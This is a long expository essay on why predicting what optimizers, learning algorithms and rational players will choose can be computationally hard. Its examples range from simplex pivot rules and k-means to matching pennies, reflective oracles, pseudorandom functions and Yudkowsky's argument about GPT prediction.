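When several policies are tied for best, the order of the improvements can determine which one the planner ends with. Suppose its current policy turns left at a junction. The left road is worth 2 and the right road is worth 3, so the planner switches to the right. Later it finds improvements further along, and both roads become worth 10. Turning left now has an appeal of zero, so the policy still turns right. If the planner had found those improvements first, it would have kept turning left. To predict which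 way the policy will turn, a predictor therefore needs the starting policy and the switching rule as well as the rewards and probabilities, and then has to work out what they lead to.

### How planning can carry out a computation

The proof starts with a circuit F that turns any string of n bits into another string of n bits. If we start with a string B and keep feeding the output back in, after $2^n$ rounds we get

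$$F^{2^n}(B).$$

Finding a single bit of this string is PSPACE-complete, because F can carry out one step of any program that uses limited memory. A 100-bit string takes about $10^{30}$ rounds. Fearnley and Savani build a decision process in which the planner performs all these rounds before reaching an optimal policy.

One part of the process is a clock, adapted from an earlier example that makes policy iteration exponentially slow. It has two output states, and the first is worth a fixed amount more than the second in one phase and the same amount less in the next. The clock has only a few states per bit, but with $n$ bits the planner goes through $2^n$ phases before it finds the best policy for those states.

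The process also contains two copies of the circuit. In the first phase, copy 0 computes F(B), and copy 1 stores the result as its input. When the clock ticks, they swap roles, so copy 1 computes F(F(B)) and copy 0 stores that. This way, one copy can keep its input fixed while the other takes in the result.

The values of states represent the bits, with a higher value for true and a lower one for false. An OR gate is easy to build because an agent that can go to either of two states will go to the better one. A NOT gate is harder because it has to turn a low value into a high one. It contains an action whose appeal is 4 if the input is false and 1 if it is true. While the circuit is computing, a switch with an appeal above 1 is always available, so the planner switches to this action only if the input is false, which raises the gate's value to the level that represents true. Advancing the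 clock has an appeal between 0.25 and 0.5, so the planner does that only after finishing all the work for the current phase.

Fearnley and Savani set these appeals using actions that usually fail. Each one moves the agent to the next state with a small probability p and otherwise leaves it where it is. An agent that keeps trying gets there eventually and loses nothing by the delay, so a policy that uses the action is worth as much as if the action always worked. But the appeal measures the gain from only one attempt, so it is multiplied by p. Fearnley and Savani can therefore postpone a switch by lowering p, without reducing its eventual value.

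After the last phase, the planner's choice between two actions in one state records one bit of the circuit's final output. The process preserves this bit with an extra state, worth twice as much as any other. The switch that makes the extra state available has an appeal of 0.2, so the planner makes that switch only after the clock has finished. Both actions then lead to the extra state and are equally good, so the planner never changes its choice between them. Anyone who can predict this choice therefore knows the bit.

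### If only one solution is best

Fearnley and Savani mention the proof's dependence on this tie as a possible criticism. If a linear program has only one best solution, anyone can predict the outcome by finding that solution in polynomial time. Slightly changing the numbers may break the tie.

They therefore also proved that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether Dantzig's rule will ever bring a given variable into the basis during the run. This result doesn't depend on there being several best solutions. For the planner, the equivalent question is whether it will ever switch to a given action.

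In the paint example, if blue earns 1.5 per litre, the only best plan is 1 litre of red and 8 of blue. Both pivot rules end there, but they take different routes. Dantzig's rule goes through the corner with 3 litres of red and no blue, then the corner with 3 litres of red and 4 of blue. The greatest-improvement rule goes through the corner with 8 litres of blue and no red.

So for linear programs and this kind of planner, predicting the final choice is harder than finding a best solution only because of tie-breaking. This limits the relevance of the proofs if we only want to know what an agent will do, not how it decides. But if we want to know whether a planner will ever consider a certain policy, the theorem about the course of the run is relevant.

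### Equilibria, local search and clusters

In other problems, the acceptable solutions need not be equally good, so slightly changing the numbers doesn't generally leave only one.

A Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is a pair of strategies, possibly randomized, such that neither player would gain by changing strategy alone. A game can have several equilibria, and the Lemke–Howson algorithm finds one using steps much like those of the simplex method. Which one it finds can depend on how it starts. Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani (2010), in *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions*, proved that finding even one of the equilibria the algorithm could return is PSPACE-complete. Finding an equilibrium without that restriction is only PPAD-complete.

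PPAD is a class of search problems whose solutions always exist and are easy to check. A problem about lines of bit strings shows how it differs from PSPACE. Suppose we can quickly compute which strings, if any, come just before and after a given string. Among the eight strings of three bits, one line might be 000 → 011 → 101 and another 110 → 010, with the other three strings forming a loop. We know that 000 is the end of a line. The problem that defines PPAD is to find any other end, so 101, 110 and 010 are all correct, and we can check each by looking at its neighbours. It is PSPACE-complete to find the other end of the line that starts at 000, which here is 101. With n bits, that line can be exponentially long, and there is no obvious short proof that a given end belongs to it.

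Goldberg and colleagues proved the same about the tracing procedure, a theory of how people choose an equilibrium. John Harsanyi proposed it in 1975 and later developed it with Reinhard Selten. The procedure starts with a simple game based on what the players initially expect of each other, gradually changes it into the real game, and follows the equilibrium as it moves. In almost all games, this leads to a single equilibrium of the real game. Computing that equilibrium is PSPACE-complete even with two players, so finding the one the theory predicts can be much harder than finding some equilibrium.

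Local search starts with any solution and keeps making small improvements. Suppose we want to divide guests between two rooms to separate people who quarrel, and some quarrels matter more than others. We can move one guest at a time until no single move helps. The result is a local optimum, which may be worse than the best division. Finding any local optimum in this problem is complete for a class called PLS, and researchers widely believe that such problems have no polynomial-time methods. Predicting which local optimum the search will reach is PSPACE-complete. Results like this go back at least to Johnson, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis in 1988, according to *On the Computational Power of Online Gradient Descent* (2018).

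A similar result holds for k-means clustering, which divides points into k groups so that the total squared distance between the points and the centres of their groups is as small as possible. Manthey, Morawietz and colleagues (2023), in *Complexity of Local Search for Euclidean Clustering Problem*, study a search that moves one point at a time to another group. They prove that deciding whether the search will reach a given local optimum is PSPACE-complete. They also prove that from some starting groupings every local optimum is exponentially many moves away, so the search is long however its moves are chosen.

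The k-means method, the most popular method for this problem, starts with k centres. It assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats this until nothing changes. If the points are the four corners of a rectangle 4 units wide and 2 units high, and there are two centres, the result depends on where the centres start. The method stops immediately whether they start at the midpoints of the left and right sides or at those of the top and bottom, but the total squared distance is 4 in the first case and 16 in the second. Predicting the result therefore requires knowing the starting centres as well as the points.

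Roughgarden and Wang (2016), in *The Complexity of the k-means Method*, proved that predicting the final centres is PSPACE-hard even if one knows the data points and the starting centres. Their proof uses a circuit that runs repeatedly on its own output. Each bit is true or false depending on which of two regions a centre moves into. Extra points and centres then reset the circuit with its previous output as the new input. Each layer of these extra points and centres doubles the number of runs, so n layers give $2^n$ runs. One centre moves away permanently if a particular string ever appears, so its final position shows whether this happened. Under the usual complexity assumptions, the result implies that nobody can greatly speed up the k-means method in the worst case without changing where it ends.

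| Problem | Procedure | Finding any solution | Finding this procedure's solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program | Simplex method with Dantzig's rule | Polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
| Markov decision process | Policy iteration, highest appeal first | Polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
| Two-player game | Lemke–Howson algorithm | PPAD-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Dividing guests between two rooms | Moving one guest at a time | PLS-complete for a local optimum | PSPACE-complete |
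| k-means clustering | Moving one point at a time | PLS-complete for a local optimum | PSPACE-complete |
| k-means clustering | k-means method | NP-hard for a best clustering | PSPACE-hard |

All of these predictions can be made with polynomial memory. But the long-run behaviour of some learning rules in games is undecidable, which means no algorithm can always predict it.

### A search that is easy to predict

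The shadow vertex rule, another pivot rule for the simplex method, can also take exponentially many steps. Yet Adler and colleagues showed that one can tell in polynomial time whether it will visit a given corner.

The rule starts with an altered problem whose best solution is the starting corner, and gradually changes it into the real one. Whenever the current corner stops being the best, the rule moves to the next one. The full version alters both the goal and the limits, but altering only the goal is enough to show how the prediction works.

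Suppose λ rises from 0 to 1. At λ = 0, the workshop loses 1 on every litre of either paint, so it is best to make nothing. At λ = 1, red earns 2 per litre and blue earns 1.5. In between, red earns 3λ − 1 and blue earns 2.5λ − 1. Making 3 litres of red and no blue is best when red doesn't make a loss and blue doesn't make a profit. This holds for λ between 1/3 and 2/5, so the rule visits this corner. For 8 litres of blue and no red to be best, λ would have to be at least 2/5 and at most 1/3, which is impossible, so the rule never visits that corner.

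This also works with many variables. A corner is on the path if and only if some λ between 0 and 1 satisfies a set of linear inequalities. Each inequality gives a lower or an upper bound on λ, so comparing the highest lower bound with the lowest upper bound shows whether such a λ exists. The proof assumes that no two bases give the same corner, which a small random change to the constraint limits ensures.

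The predictor looks at one corner instead of re-running the method to compute the corners before it. If the path is exponentially long, this saves an exponential amount of work. This works because every corner on the path is the best solution for some λ, and the predictor can check that at the corner itself. No such test is known for Dantzig's usual rule, and Fearnley and Savani's result about the variables that enter the basis suggests that there may not be one.

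Some questions about such a path are hard, though. Disser and Skutella studied linear programs that change linearly with one parameter, as they do under the shadow vertex rule. They proved that it is NP-hard to count the corners that are optimal for some value of the parameter, or to tell whether any of the optimal solutions uses a given variable. Someone may therefore be able to check quickly whether the run visits a given corner without knowing how many corners it will visit.

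### The linear programming results of November 2026

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released solutions to two of the biggest open problems about linear programming, as Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. One is a strongly polynomial algorithm, which means that the number of arithmetic operations it needs is polynomial in the number of variables and constraints, however long the input numbers are. In earlier polynomial-time methods, the number of operations could also grow with the number of digits in the input.

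The algorithm finds a best solution, but not necessarily the one the simplex method would find. Linear programs could already be solved in polynomial time, so the difference in difficulty between solving them and predicting Dantzig's rule remains. Kalai mentions another new result, a polynomial-time algorithm for optimal strategies in zero-sum games with chance moves and perfect information, but it also doesn't predict which optimal strategy some other search procedure would choose.

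OpenAI also disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The conjecture was that, for a polyhedron with n faces in d dimensions, the number of edges one must follow to get from one corner to another is at most some polynomial in n and d. Hirsch originally asked whether n − d edges are always enough. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but it exceeded this limit by only 5%, so a polynomial limit remained possible.

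On some linear programs, the simplex method needs more than polynomially many steps with any pivot rule if it moves only along edges between exact corners. This holds even if the best route is known in advance, as Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. Adler and colleagues had pointed out that such a result wouldn't rule out fast pivot rules that also pass through points outside the allowed region.

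The disproof doesn't make any of these runs harder to predict. The test for the shadow vertex rule works however long the path is, and the PSPACE-completeness theorems already concerned exponentially long runs.

### Why the runs are usually short

The simplex method has been one of the fastest ways to solve linear programs in practice for decades. The polyhedra in the new disproof are far larger than any that people will ever work with. Huiberts, citing an AI model, gives the dimension of the smallest as $10^{10^{19}}$. She also points out that real software doesn't move between exact corners. It uses many tricks, including small changes to the limits or costs. She and her colleagues have proved that simplex methods with changes to the limits run in polynomial time.

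Mathematicians had tried to explain the method's speed since the early 1980s. According to Adler and colleagues, these attempts initially stalled because nobody could predict the path. To calculate the average length of a run, one would add up each corner's probability of being on the path. Borgwardt and Smale made progress by using the shadow vertex rule, which makes it possible to tell whether a corner is on the path. They and others then proved that runs are short on average for certain random distributions of linear programs.

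Real problems may not look like random ones, so Spielman and Teng considered worst-case linear programs with small random errors added to their numbers. They proved that a simplex method with the shadow vertex rule then takes polynomial time on average. Roughgarden and Wang note a similar theorem for the k-means method: if the points have random errors with standard deviation σ added to them, the expected running time is polynomial in the input size and 1/σ. Instances that depend on finely tuned numbers, like those in the hardness proofs, are therefore unlikely to arise by accident in noisy data. For Dantzig's usual rule, the evidence that runs are short comes mostly from experience.

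If a run is short, a predictor that has the program and its starting point can re-run the program. When several solutions are equally good, random changes to the costs may determine which one the program picks, in which case the predictor also needs to know the program's random numbers.

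## Proofs about rational players who must predict each other

Predicting an opponent in a game may change what the opponent does, whereas the simplex method takes the same path whether or not anyone predicts it. If two players each do what is best given what they expect of the other, one player's prediction leads to an action, and the other player may respond by doing something new. Young (2007), in *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning*, calls this feedback loop "a central and inescapable feature" of such situations.

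### Matching pennies with unknown tastes

In matching pennies, Ann and Ben each turn a penny to heads or tails at the same time. Ann wins a dollar from Ben if the pennies match and loses a dollar to him if they don't. In the only Nash equilibrium, each player chooses heads or tails with equal probability. Neither can foresee a particular move, but each knows the other's probabilities and so predicts as well as anyone could.

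Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, replace the dollars with prizes:

| | Ben plays heads | Ben plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| Ann plays heads | Ben buys Ann an ice cream | Ann buys Ben a coke |
| Ann plays tails | Ann buys Ben chips | Ben buys Ann a milkshake |

They play once a day and their tastes never change, but neither knows how much the other likes each prize. For ten days Ben alternates between tails and heads, ending with heads. Ann may therefore expect tails on day eleven and play tails to match. But if Ben predicts Ann well, he expects this and plays heads, so her prediction is wrong. Because Ann wants to match and Ben wants to differ, at least one prediction is wrong whenever their predictions lead both players to a definite action. If both predict well, at least one of them must be about to choose at random.

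A rational player chooses at random only if both actions seem exactly equally good. Suppose Ben values a coke at 1 and chips at 1.1, and loses 1 whenever he buys Ann something. If he thinks Ann will play heads with probability p, heads is worth 1.1(1 − p) − p to him, and tails is worth p − (1 − p). These are equal only if p is 21/41, or about 51.2%. He is certain to play heads if p is 51% and tails if it is 52%.

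Ben's forecast can depend only on the moves so far. After ten days there are $4^{10}$ possible histories, so any one forecasting method can produce at most about a million different forecasts for day eleven. If Ben's tastes were drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability that they exactly fit one of these forecasts is zero. The same is true on every later day. James Jordan used this kind of argument in 1993 for players who ignore the future.

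### The theorem

Foster and Young proved that planning ahead doesn't help. They start with a two-player zero-sum game in which every equilibrium gives some probability to every action, as in matching pennies, and add a small random amount to each payoff that then stays fixed. Both players know the distribution of these amounts, but each learns only the ones added to their own payoffs. Each player always follows the plan with the highest expected payoff given their forecasts, and may discount future payoffs at any rate.

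Let $p_t$ be the probabilities that a player forecasts for the opponent's actions on day t, and $q_t$ the probabilities with which the opponent really chooses. The player learns to predict if

$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}|p_t-q_t|^2=0$$

Learning to predict doesn't require a player to foresee the result of a coin toss, and a player may keep making bad forecasts if they become rare enough. Foster and Young conclude that if the random amounts are small enough, then for almost all payoffs, with probability 1, at least one player never learns to predict the other. Their play doesn't come close to a Nash equilibrium either.

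For patient players, the proof supposes that both forecast well over a long stretch of days. One player's winnings are roughly the other's losses, and either can get close to zero by tossing a fair coin, so neither can expect to gain much. Neither can favour one action too much, because the other would foresee this and exploit it. Both therefore choose at random on every day of the stretch. Ben, for example, must then be exactly indifferent between playing heads every day of the stretch and playing tails every day, with the best possible play afterwards in either case. Foster and Young show that if the stretch is long enough, such a tie has probability zero.

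More computing power would not remove this limit, because the theorem covers every method of forecasting from past moves, including those no computer could carry out. The players don't know each other's tastes, and the moves don't reveal them precisely enough. Even if Ann drew exactly the right conclusions from Ben's moves, her forecasts would be right only on average over all the people Ben might be. For almost every one of those people, they would not be close to right.

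An outside observer may have an easier task. Suppose that from day eleven both players use fictitious play: each assumes that the other will play heads as often as in the past, and chooses the better response. In Foster and Young's example, Ann played heads on six of the first ten days and Ben on five. With the tastes described above, Ben will play tails on day eleven, while Ann gives tails a probability of only 50%. Anyone who knows Ben's tastes and his rule can predict his choice by counting how often Ann has played heads. Someone who knows neither can still predict the long-run frequencies, because in games like matching pennies they approach the equilibrium.

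The theorem also depends on the players being exact optimizers. If Ann and Ben both tossed fair coins, and knew this, their forecasts would be perfect. Ben would lose only 0.025 a day compared with always playing heads, but an exact optimizer wouldn't accept even that loss. People might accept it, so data on human play in such games can't refute the theorem.

### Beliefs with a grain of truth

Eight years earlier, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, had shown that rational players can learn to predict each other in a repeated game. Each player starts with beliefs about the strategies the others will use throughout the game, and updates them by Bayes' rule. The beliefs contain a "grain of truth" if they give positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others really use. If every player's beliefs meet this condition, the players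 eventually predict each other accurately and play approximately a Nash equilibrium.

To see why a small probability is enough, suppose that Ben follows a fixed pattern and that Ann initially gives this pattern a probability of 1 in 1,000. The probability she gives to his whole series of moves can then never fall below 1 in 1,000. Each time she gives his next move a probability of one half or less, the probability of the whole series falls by at least half, so this can happen at most nine times, no matter how long they play.

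Beliefs like this exist for some games. In each round of the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. A player always scores higher in a single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until someone defects, and will defect from then on. The best response is a strategy of the same kind, so the beliefs contain a grain of truth. But *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) points out that this no longer works if the players also consider tit for tat, the strategy of copying the opponent's last move, because the best response may then be a strategy that neither player considered possible.

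The economist John Nachbar argued in 1997 that this difficulty is typical. Foster and Young illustrate his point with matching pennies. Suppose Ann and Ben each believe that the other chooses an action every day by tossing a biased coin, and each tries to learn the other's bias. Each will almost always find one action slightly better and play it with certainty. Neither is tossing a coin, so each assigns zero probability to the other's true strategy.

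Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, summarize Nachbar's general result. In games like matching pennies, no set of strategies can meet all of these conditions:

- Each player learns to predict the other's actions.
- The set is closed under simple changes, such as exchanging heads and tails.
- Every randomized strategy in the set has a deterministic counterpart there, which makes only moves that the randomized one makes with more than some fixed probability.
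- Each player always has a nearly best response in the set.

The conflict arises roughly as follows. Suppose Ann uses some strategy from the set. The set also contains that strategy's deterministic counterpart and the counterpart's reverse, which plays tails where the counterpart plays heads. If Ben uses the reverse, Ann learns to predict him and ought to match him every time. But by construction, her strategy keeps playing the wrong action with more than some fixed probability. So no strategy in the set is a good response to every strategy in it.

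### Optimizers that share an oracle

If Ann tries to predict Ben by running his program, and his program predicts her by running hers, neither run ever ends. Leike and colleagues avoid this with a *reflective oracle*. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers a program's questions in a single step. This one answers questions of the form "does this program output heads with a probability greater than p?", where the program may itself use the oracle. The answer must be yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less, but the oracle may answer at random if the probability is exactly p.

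Suppose Ann plays heads if the oracle answers that Ben is more likely to play heads than tails, and Ben plays tails if it answers that Ann is more likely to play heads. No pair of definite answers is consistent, for the same reason that no pair of definite predictions was. But the rules let the oracle answer at random when a player's probability of playing heads is exactly one half. If it answers both questions by tossing a fair coin, both players have that probability, so its random answers are allowed. Being able to answer at random also prevents a contradiction when an agent does the opposite of what a forecast says it will do.

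Leike and colleagues consider all the strategies that a program with this oracle can carry out. They include everything that an ordinary program can do, and also the best responses to beliefs about these same strategies. To choose between heads and tails, an optimizer can write a program that outputs heads with probability

$$\frac{V(\text{heads})-V(\text{tails})+1}{2}$$

where V is the expected value of each action on a scale from 0 to 1. It then asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than one half. If one action is better, the answer identifies it. If they are equally good, a random answer does no harm. This set of strategies therefore contains its own optimizers, which is unusual, since an optimizer typically needs more computing power than the players it faces.

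Wyeth and colleagues explain why this is compatible with the impossibility results. Some randomized strategies in the set have no deterministic counterpart in it, so one of Nachbar's conditions fails. Foster and Young's argument requires payoffs that can take any real value in some range, which this setting excludes. The oracle's answers can also make two actions exactly equal in value, so ties no longer depend on luck.

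No ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues prove that at least one is limit-computable, meaning a program can produce a series of estimates that converge on its answers, although nobody can tell how close the estimates are at any moment. Their program guesses answers to the first k questions, runs the programs in those questions for k steps to check for contradictions, and then increases k. If it finds no consistent way to continue, it revises earlier guesses.

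A player with the oracle can predict an opponent without running the opponent's program. The player can find the probability of an action to within one millionth by asking twenty questions, each of which halves the possible range. The optimizer uses the same oracle to choose its own action, so both prediction and optimization require more than ordinary computation here.

The players must also know what game they are playing. Leike and colleagues describe two players, Ann and Ben, who don't know that their game is matching pennies. Ann repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and Ben always plays heads. Ben wins only a third of the time, although he could win every time by playing the opposite of each of her moves. He never tries this, because he started out almost certain that any departure from heads would end all his rewards. *Thompson sampling* solves this problem by having each player pick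 a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, act on it for a while, and then pick again. The players then experiment enough to approach an equilibrium even in unknown games.

Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, found that the 2016 paper hadn't fully proved that its strategies solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They supplied a proof for known repeated games, without Thompson sampling. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future eventually choose heads and tails with nearly equal probability. But all the players must use the same oracle, a critical assumption that the researchers concede is hard to justify. They suggest that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture. Their proof shows that optimizers can hold consistent beliefs about each other, but it doesn't explain how real ones would arrive at those beliefs.

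### Players who follow simple learning rules

Bounded choosers can be unpredictable in the long run even if everything about them is known. Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022), in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete*, study the *replicator dynamic*, in which players gradually shift probability towards actions that earn more than their current average. If two players have the same payoff table A and start with the same probabilities, the probability $x_i$ of action i changes at the rate

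$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=x_i\left((Ax)_i-x^{\mathsf T}Ax\right)$$

Here $(Ax)_i$ is what action i earns and $x^{\mathsf T}Ax$ is the average.

Andrade and colleagues prove that for some payoff table, this rule can simulate any computer program. The starting probabilities encode the program and its input, and the players' probabilities enter a particular region if and only if the program halts with a particular output. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will halt, so no algorithm can determine for every starting point whether play will reach a given region. Andrade and colleagues derived the table from equations that other researchers had built to show that an idealized fluid can carry out any computation. The table needs at most about $10^{17}$ actions, though this bound is probably far too high.

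The next moment of play is still easy to predict from the formula, but whether a given event will *ever* happen is undecidable. The proof also requires players who adjust continuously. For a common rule that adjusts in separate steps, Andrade and colleagues could simulate only programs with a known limit on their running time, because the bound on the error grows exponentially with the number of steps. Whether the stepwise rule can simulate every program is an open question.

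Economists often predict a Nash equilibrium on the grounds that players will eventually reach one. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, conjecture that no learning rule whose steps each take polynomial time leads to an equilibrium in every game, unless P equals PPAD, in which case finding an equilibrium also takes only polynomial time. The known hardness of finding equilibria doesn't prove the conjecture, because such a rule might need exponentially many steps.

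Such rules do exist if their steps are allowed to be hard to compute. For example, the players could pick an equilibrium and move towards it in a straight line. But anyone who can compute one step of this rule knows a line that contains the equilibrium, and Biggar and colleagues give a polynomial-time method for finding all the equilibria on a line. Predicting the first step is therefore as hard as finding an equilibrium.

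Biggar and colleagues also prove a weaker version of their conjecture. If the rule comes with a measure of progress computable in polynomial time, then PPAD equals CLS, a smaller class that researchers generally believe to be different. Without such a measure, the conjecture is open, and the usual kind of proof probably won't work. That proof would use an algorithm that looks up the rule's next step at polynomially many points and uses the results to find an equilibrium. Biggar and colleagues show that if P differs from PPAD, there are games where the results can be ones the algorithm could have computed without looking them up, and still fit a rule that always leads to an equilibrium.

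They suggest instead predicting where the replicator dynamic leads, and conjecture that a polynomial-time algorithm can identify the set of states in which play eventually settles, given the game and the starting point. This doesn't obviously conflict with the undecidability result, since one might know that set without knowing whether play will ever visit a particular part of it.

### A weak predictor and a strong agent

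In 2010, Gary Drescher proposed "agent simulates predictor", a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has much less computing power than the agent. The agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one that contains $1,000. Beforehand, the predictor examined the agent's program and put $1 million in the closed box if and only if it predicted that the agent would leave the open box. The predictor is a small program without enough time to run the agent, while the agent knows the predictor's program and has plenty of time to run it.

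Suppose the agent does this, treats the resulting prediction as a fixed fact and then picks whatever pays more. Whether or not the million is there, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking the closed box alone, so the agent takes both. The predictor can prove this in a few lines from the structure of the agent's program, without carrying out the agent's long computation. It therefore leaves the closed box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. A trivial program that always takes only the closed box gets $1 million.

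In matching pennies, Ben's best action changes with Ann's prediction, so no definite prediction can be right once he knows it. In Drescher's puzzle, the agent's best action is the same whatever the prediction, so learning the prediction doesn't help the agent make it wrong. The puzzle is consistent with the proof that predicting an exact optimizer's whole choice can't be easier than optimizing, because once the prediction is fixed, finding the better of the two options takes almost no computation. The agent's extra computing power therefore makes no difference to its choice.

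The predictor needs the agent's program to have a structure that permits a short proof. If the code is obscure, the predictor may not find a proof in the time it has. Some decision theorists think the agent's way of choosing is wrong, and that before it works out the prediction, it should commit to taking only the closed box. A weak predictor could foresee that choice just as easily, if a short proof shows that the agent will keep to it.

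## Proofs about predicting from observed behaviour alone

A predictor without the chooser's program may have only a record of past choices. In 1950 Alan Turing described a small program he had written for the computer at the University of Manchester that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He would "defy anyone" to learn enough from its replies to predict its answer to an untried number, and he doubted that even a thousand years of observation would be enough.

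Copeland and Proudfoot suggest in *Turing's Wager?* (2023) that the program imitated a cipher machine, perhaps a version of Tunny, which the German army used in the Second World War. Tunny turned each letter into five bits and combined them with five more, which depended on the positions of its rotating wheels and the pins around their rims. The pin settings of a ten-wheel version fit into 403 bits, well within the 40,000 bits of storage that Turing's program had. The Manchester computer could carry out about 1,000 instructions in two seconds, so anyone who knew the settings could compute a reply with little work.

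Some later writers credited Turing with an argument they called "Turing's Wager". In this argument, the brain is far more complicated than Turing's program, so if nobody can work out the program's calculations from outside, nobody will work out the brain's in any practical length of time. Copeland and Proudfoot found no such argument in Turing's writings. They also point out that it is invalid, because people design ciphers to hide how they work, and a more complicated system not designed that way may be easier to figure out. Turing used his program only to show that behaviour can follow exact laws even if observers fail to find them.

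### Short programs with unpredictable replies

Turing issued a challenge without a proof. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali turned the idea into a theorem in *How to Construct Random Functions*, assuming only that one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute, but given its output for a random input, no efficient method has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that produces that output.

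Goldreich and his co-authors build a *pseudorandom function* from any one-way function and a random secret key. Anyone with the key can compute its outputs in polynomial time. An observer without the key can request its outputs on any inputs they choose, but cannot distinguish it in polynomial time from a function whose outputs are all random.

The construction uses a generator that stretches a short random string into one twice as long, which no efficient observer can tell from a random string. To compute a reply, we apply the generator to the key and keep the left half if the first bit of the input is 0, or the right half if it is 1. We then apply the generator to that half, use the second bit to choose again, and repeat this for each remaining bit. For the input 011, we keep the left half, then the right, then the right again. With 100-bit inputs there are $2^{100}$ replies, but computing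 each one takes only 100 steps.

Prediction is impossible because a predictor could also be used to test for randomness. If an observer could guess one bit of a new reply correctly 60% of the time, the same method would be right only half the time on a truly random function. Counting the correct guesses would therefore soon distinguish the two functions.

The observer has enough information but too little computing time. As MIT lecture notes on cryptography point out, an $n$-bit key allows at most $2^n$ functions. Someone with unlimited time could compute the next bit under every possible key, predict the majority result, and then discard the keys that were wrong. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining keys, so with a 100-bit key this predictor makes at most 100 mistakes, however long the record gets.

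An exact optimizer can be equally unpredictable. Suppose an optimizer packs a new bag every day, exactly two packings tie for best, and it breaks the tie with a pseudorandom function of the day's weights and values. An observer who can find both packings but doesn't have the function's secret key still has only about a 50% chance of naming the one it chooses. The key can also be part of the goal. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for calling heads on days when the function outputs 1 and tails on days when it outputs 0, and no reward otherwise. The agent can optimize perfectly with little computation, but nobody without the key can predict its calls efficiently.

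### If one-way functions don't exist

The theorem needs a stronger assumption than the proofs about exact optimizers do. One-way functions can't exist if P equals NP, but nobody has shown that they exist if P and NP differ.

A theorem of Impagliazzo and Levin describes what happens without them. *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) states it for a program M that takes an input $x$, uses random bits $r$ and produces an output $M(x;r)$. An extrapolator N sees only $x$ and the output, and has to supply random bits of its own that could have led to that output. It succeeds if the pairs

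$$(r,\;M(x;r)) \qquad\text{and}\qquad (N(x,M(x;r)),\;M(x;r))$$

have nearly the same distribution. Efficient extrapolators exist for every efficient program if and only if there are no one-way functions. (In this version, each extrapolator has to work only at infinitely many input lengths.)

For a chooser, $r$ might include its secret key, and the output might be the record of its choices. The extrapolator then draws a key that fits the record, with about the right probability. Without knowing the real key, the predictor can run the chooser with the drawn key to see what it would do next, and repeat this with more drawn keys to estimate the probability of each choice.

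The predictor still has to know the program M. Hirahara and Nanashima remove this requirement in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*. If there are no one-way functions, their learner can predict distributions that change over time without knowing anything about them beforehand. *Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* (2024) proves that, under the same assumption, everything an efficient program can generate is predictable bit by bit in a large share of cases.

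Pessiland is a hypothetical world in which NP problems are hard on average but one-way functions don't exist. In that world, optimizing is often hard even on typical instances, but efficient learners can predict efficient choosers from their behaviour. Nobody has ruled out that we live in Pessiland, so the hardness of optimizing isn't known to imply that efficient choosers are hard to predict.

### Choosers who know the answer in advance

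A chooser can also make prediction hard by starting from the answer. Suppose Ben secretly picks the primes 47 and 83, announces their product, 3,901, and later names the primes. Ben only has to multiply, but Ann has to factor 3,901 to predict what he will name. If she tries the primes in order, she reaches 47 on the fifteenth attempt. A computer can multiply two primes of several hundred digits almost instantly, but cryptographers rely on factoring the product being infeasible. Once Ben has named the smaller prime, Ann can predict the other with a single division.

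Again, Ann has all the information she needs, since only one pair of primes gives that product. *Number theoretic constructions of efficient pseudo random functions* describes a pseudorandom function that is secure if it is hard to factor Blum integers, which are products of two primes that each leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, as 47 and 83 do.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's post *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* uses the example of the primes to answer the argument that a system trained to imitate people can't become more capable than they are. The post is about OpenAI's GPT language models, which learn by predicting the next word of text that people have written. Yudkowsky writes that the internet probably contains a list of products followed by their prime factors. The person who wrote the list only had to multiply the primes, but a model has to factor each product to predict the list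 perfectly.

Most of Yudkowsky's other examples don't involve secrets. The results section of a scientific paper reports what researchers observed, and predicting those results may take more insight than writing them down. People may spend hours on a text that the model has to predict word by word, with a fixed amount of computation for each word. Predicting which mistake someone will make requires detailed knowledge of them, even though making the mistake takes no skill. Yudkowsky concludes that the task GPTs are trained on is harder than being a human.

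Jan Kulveit objected that this compares a task with a level of performance. We can infer little about people's abilities from the fact that some of them try to predict lottery numbers. Human brains also try to predict what they will perceive, and that task has no upper limit either. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, for instance, had to predict the combined results of huge numbers of particle collisions. What a system learns depends on its architecture and its limited resources. A model with limited computation would waste effort if it tried to model random errors or factor large numbers.

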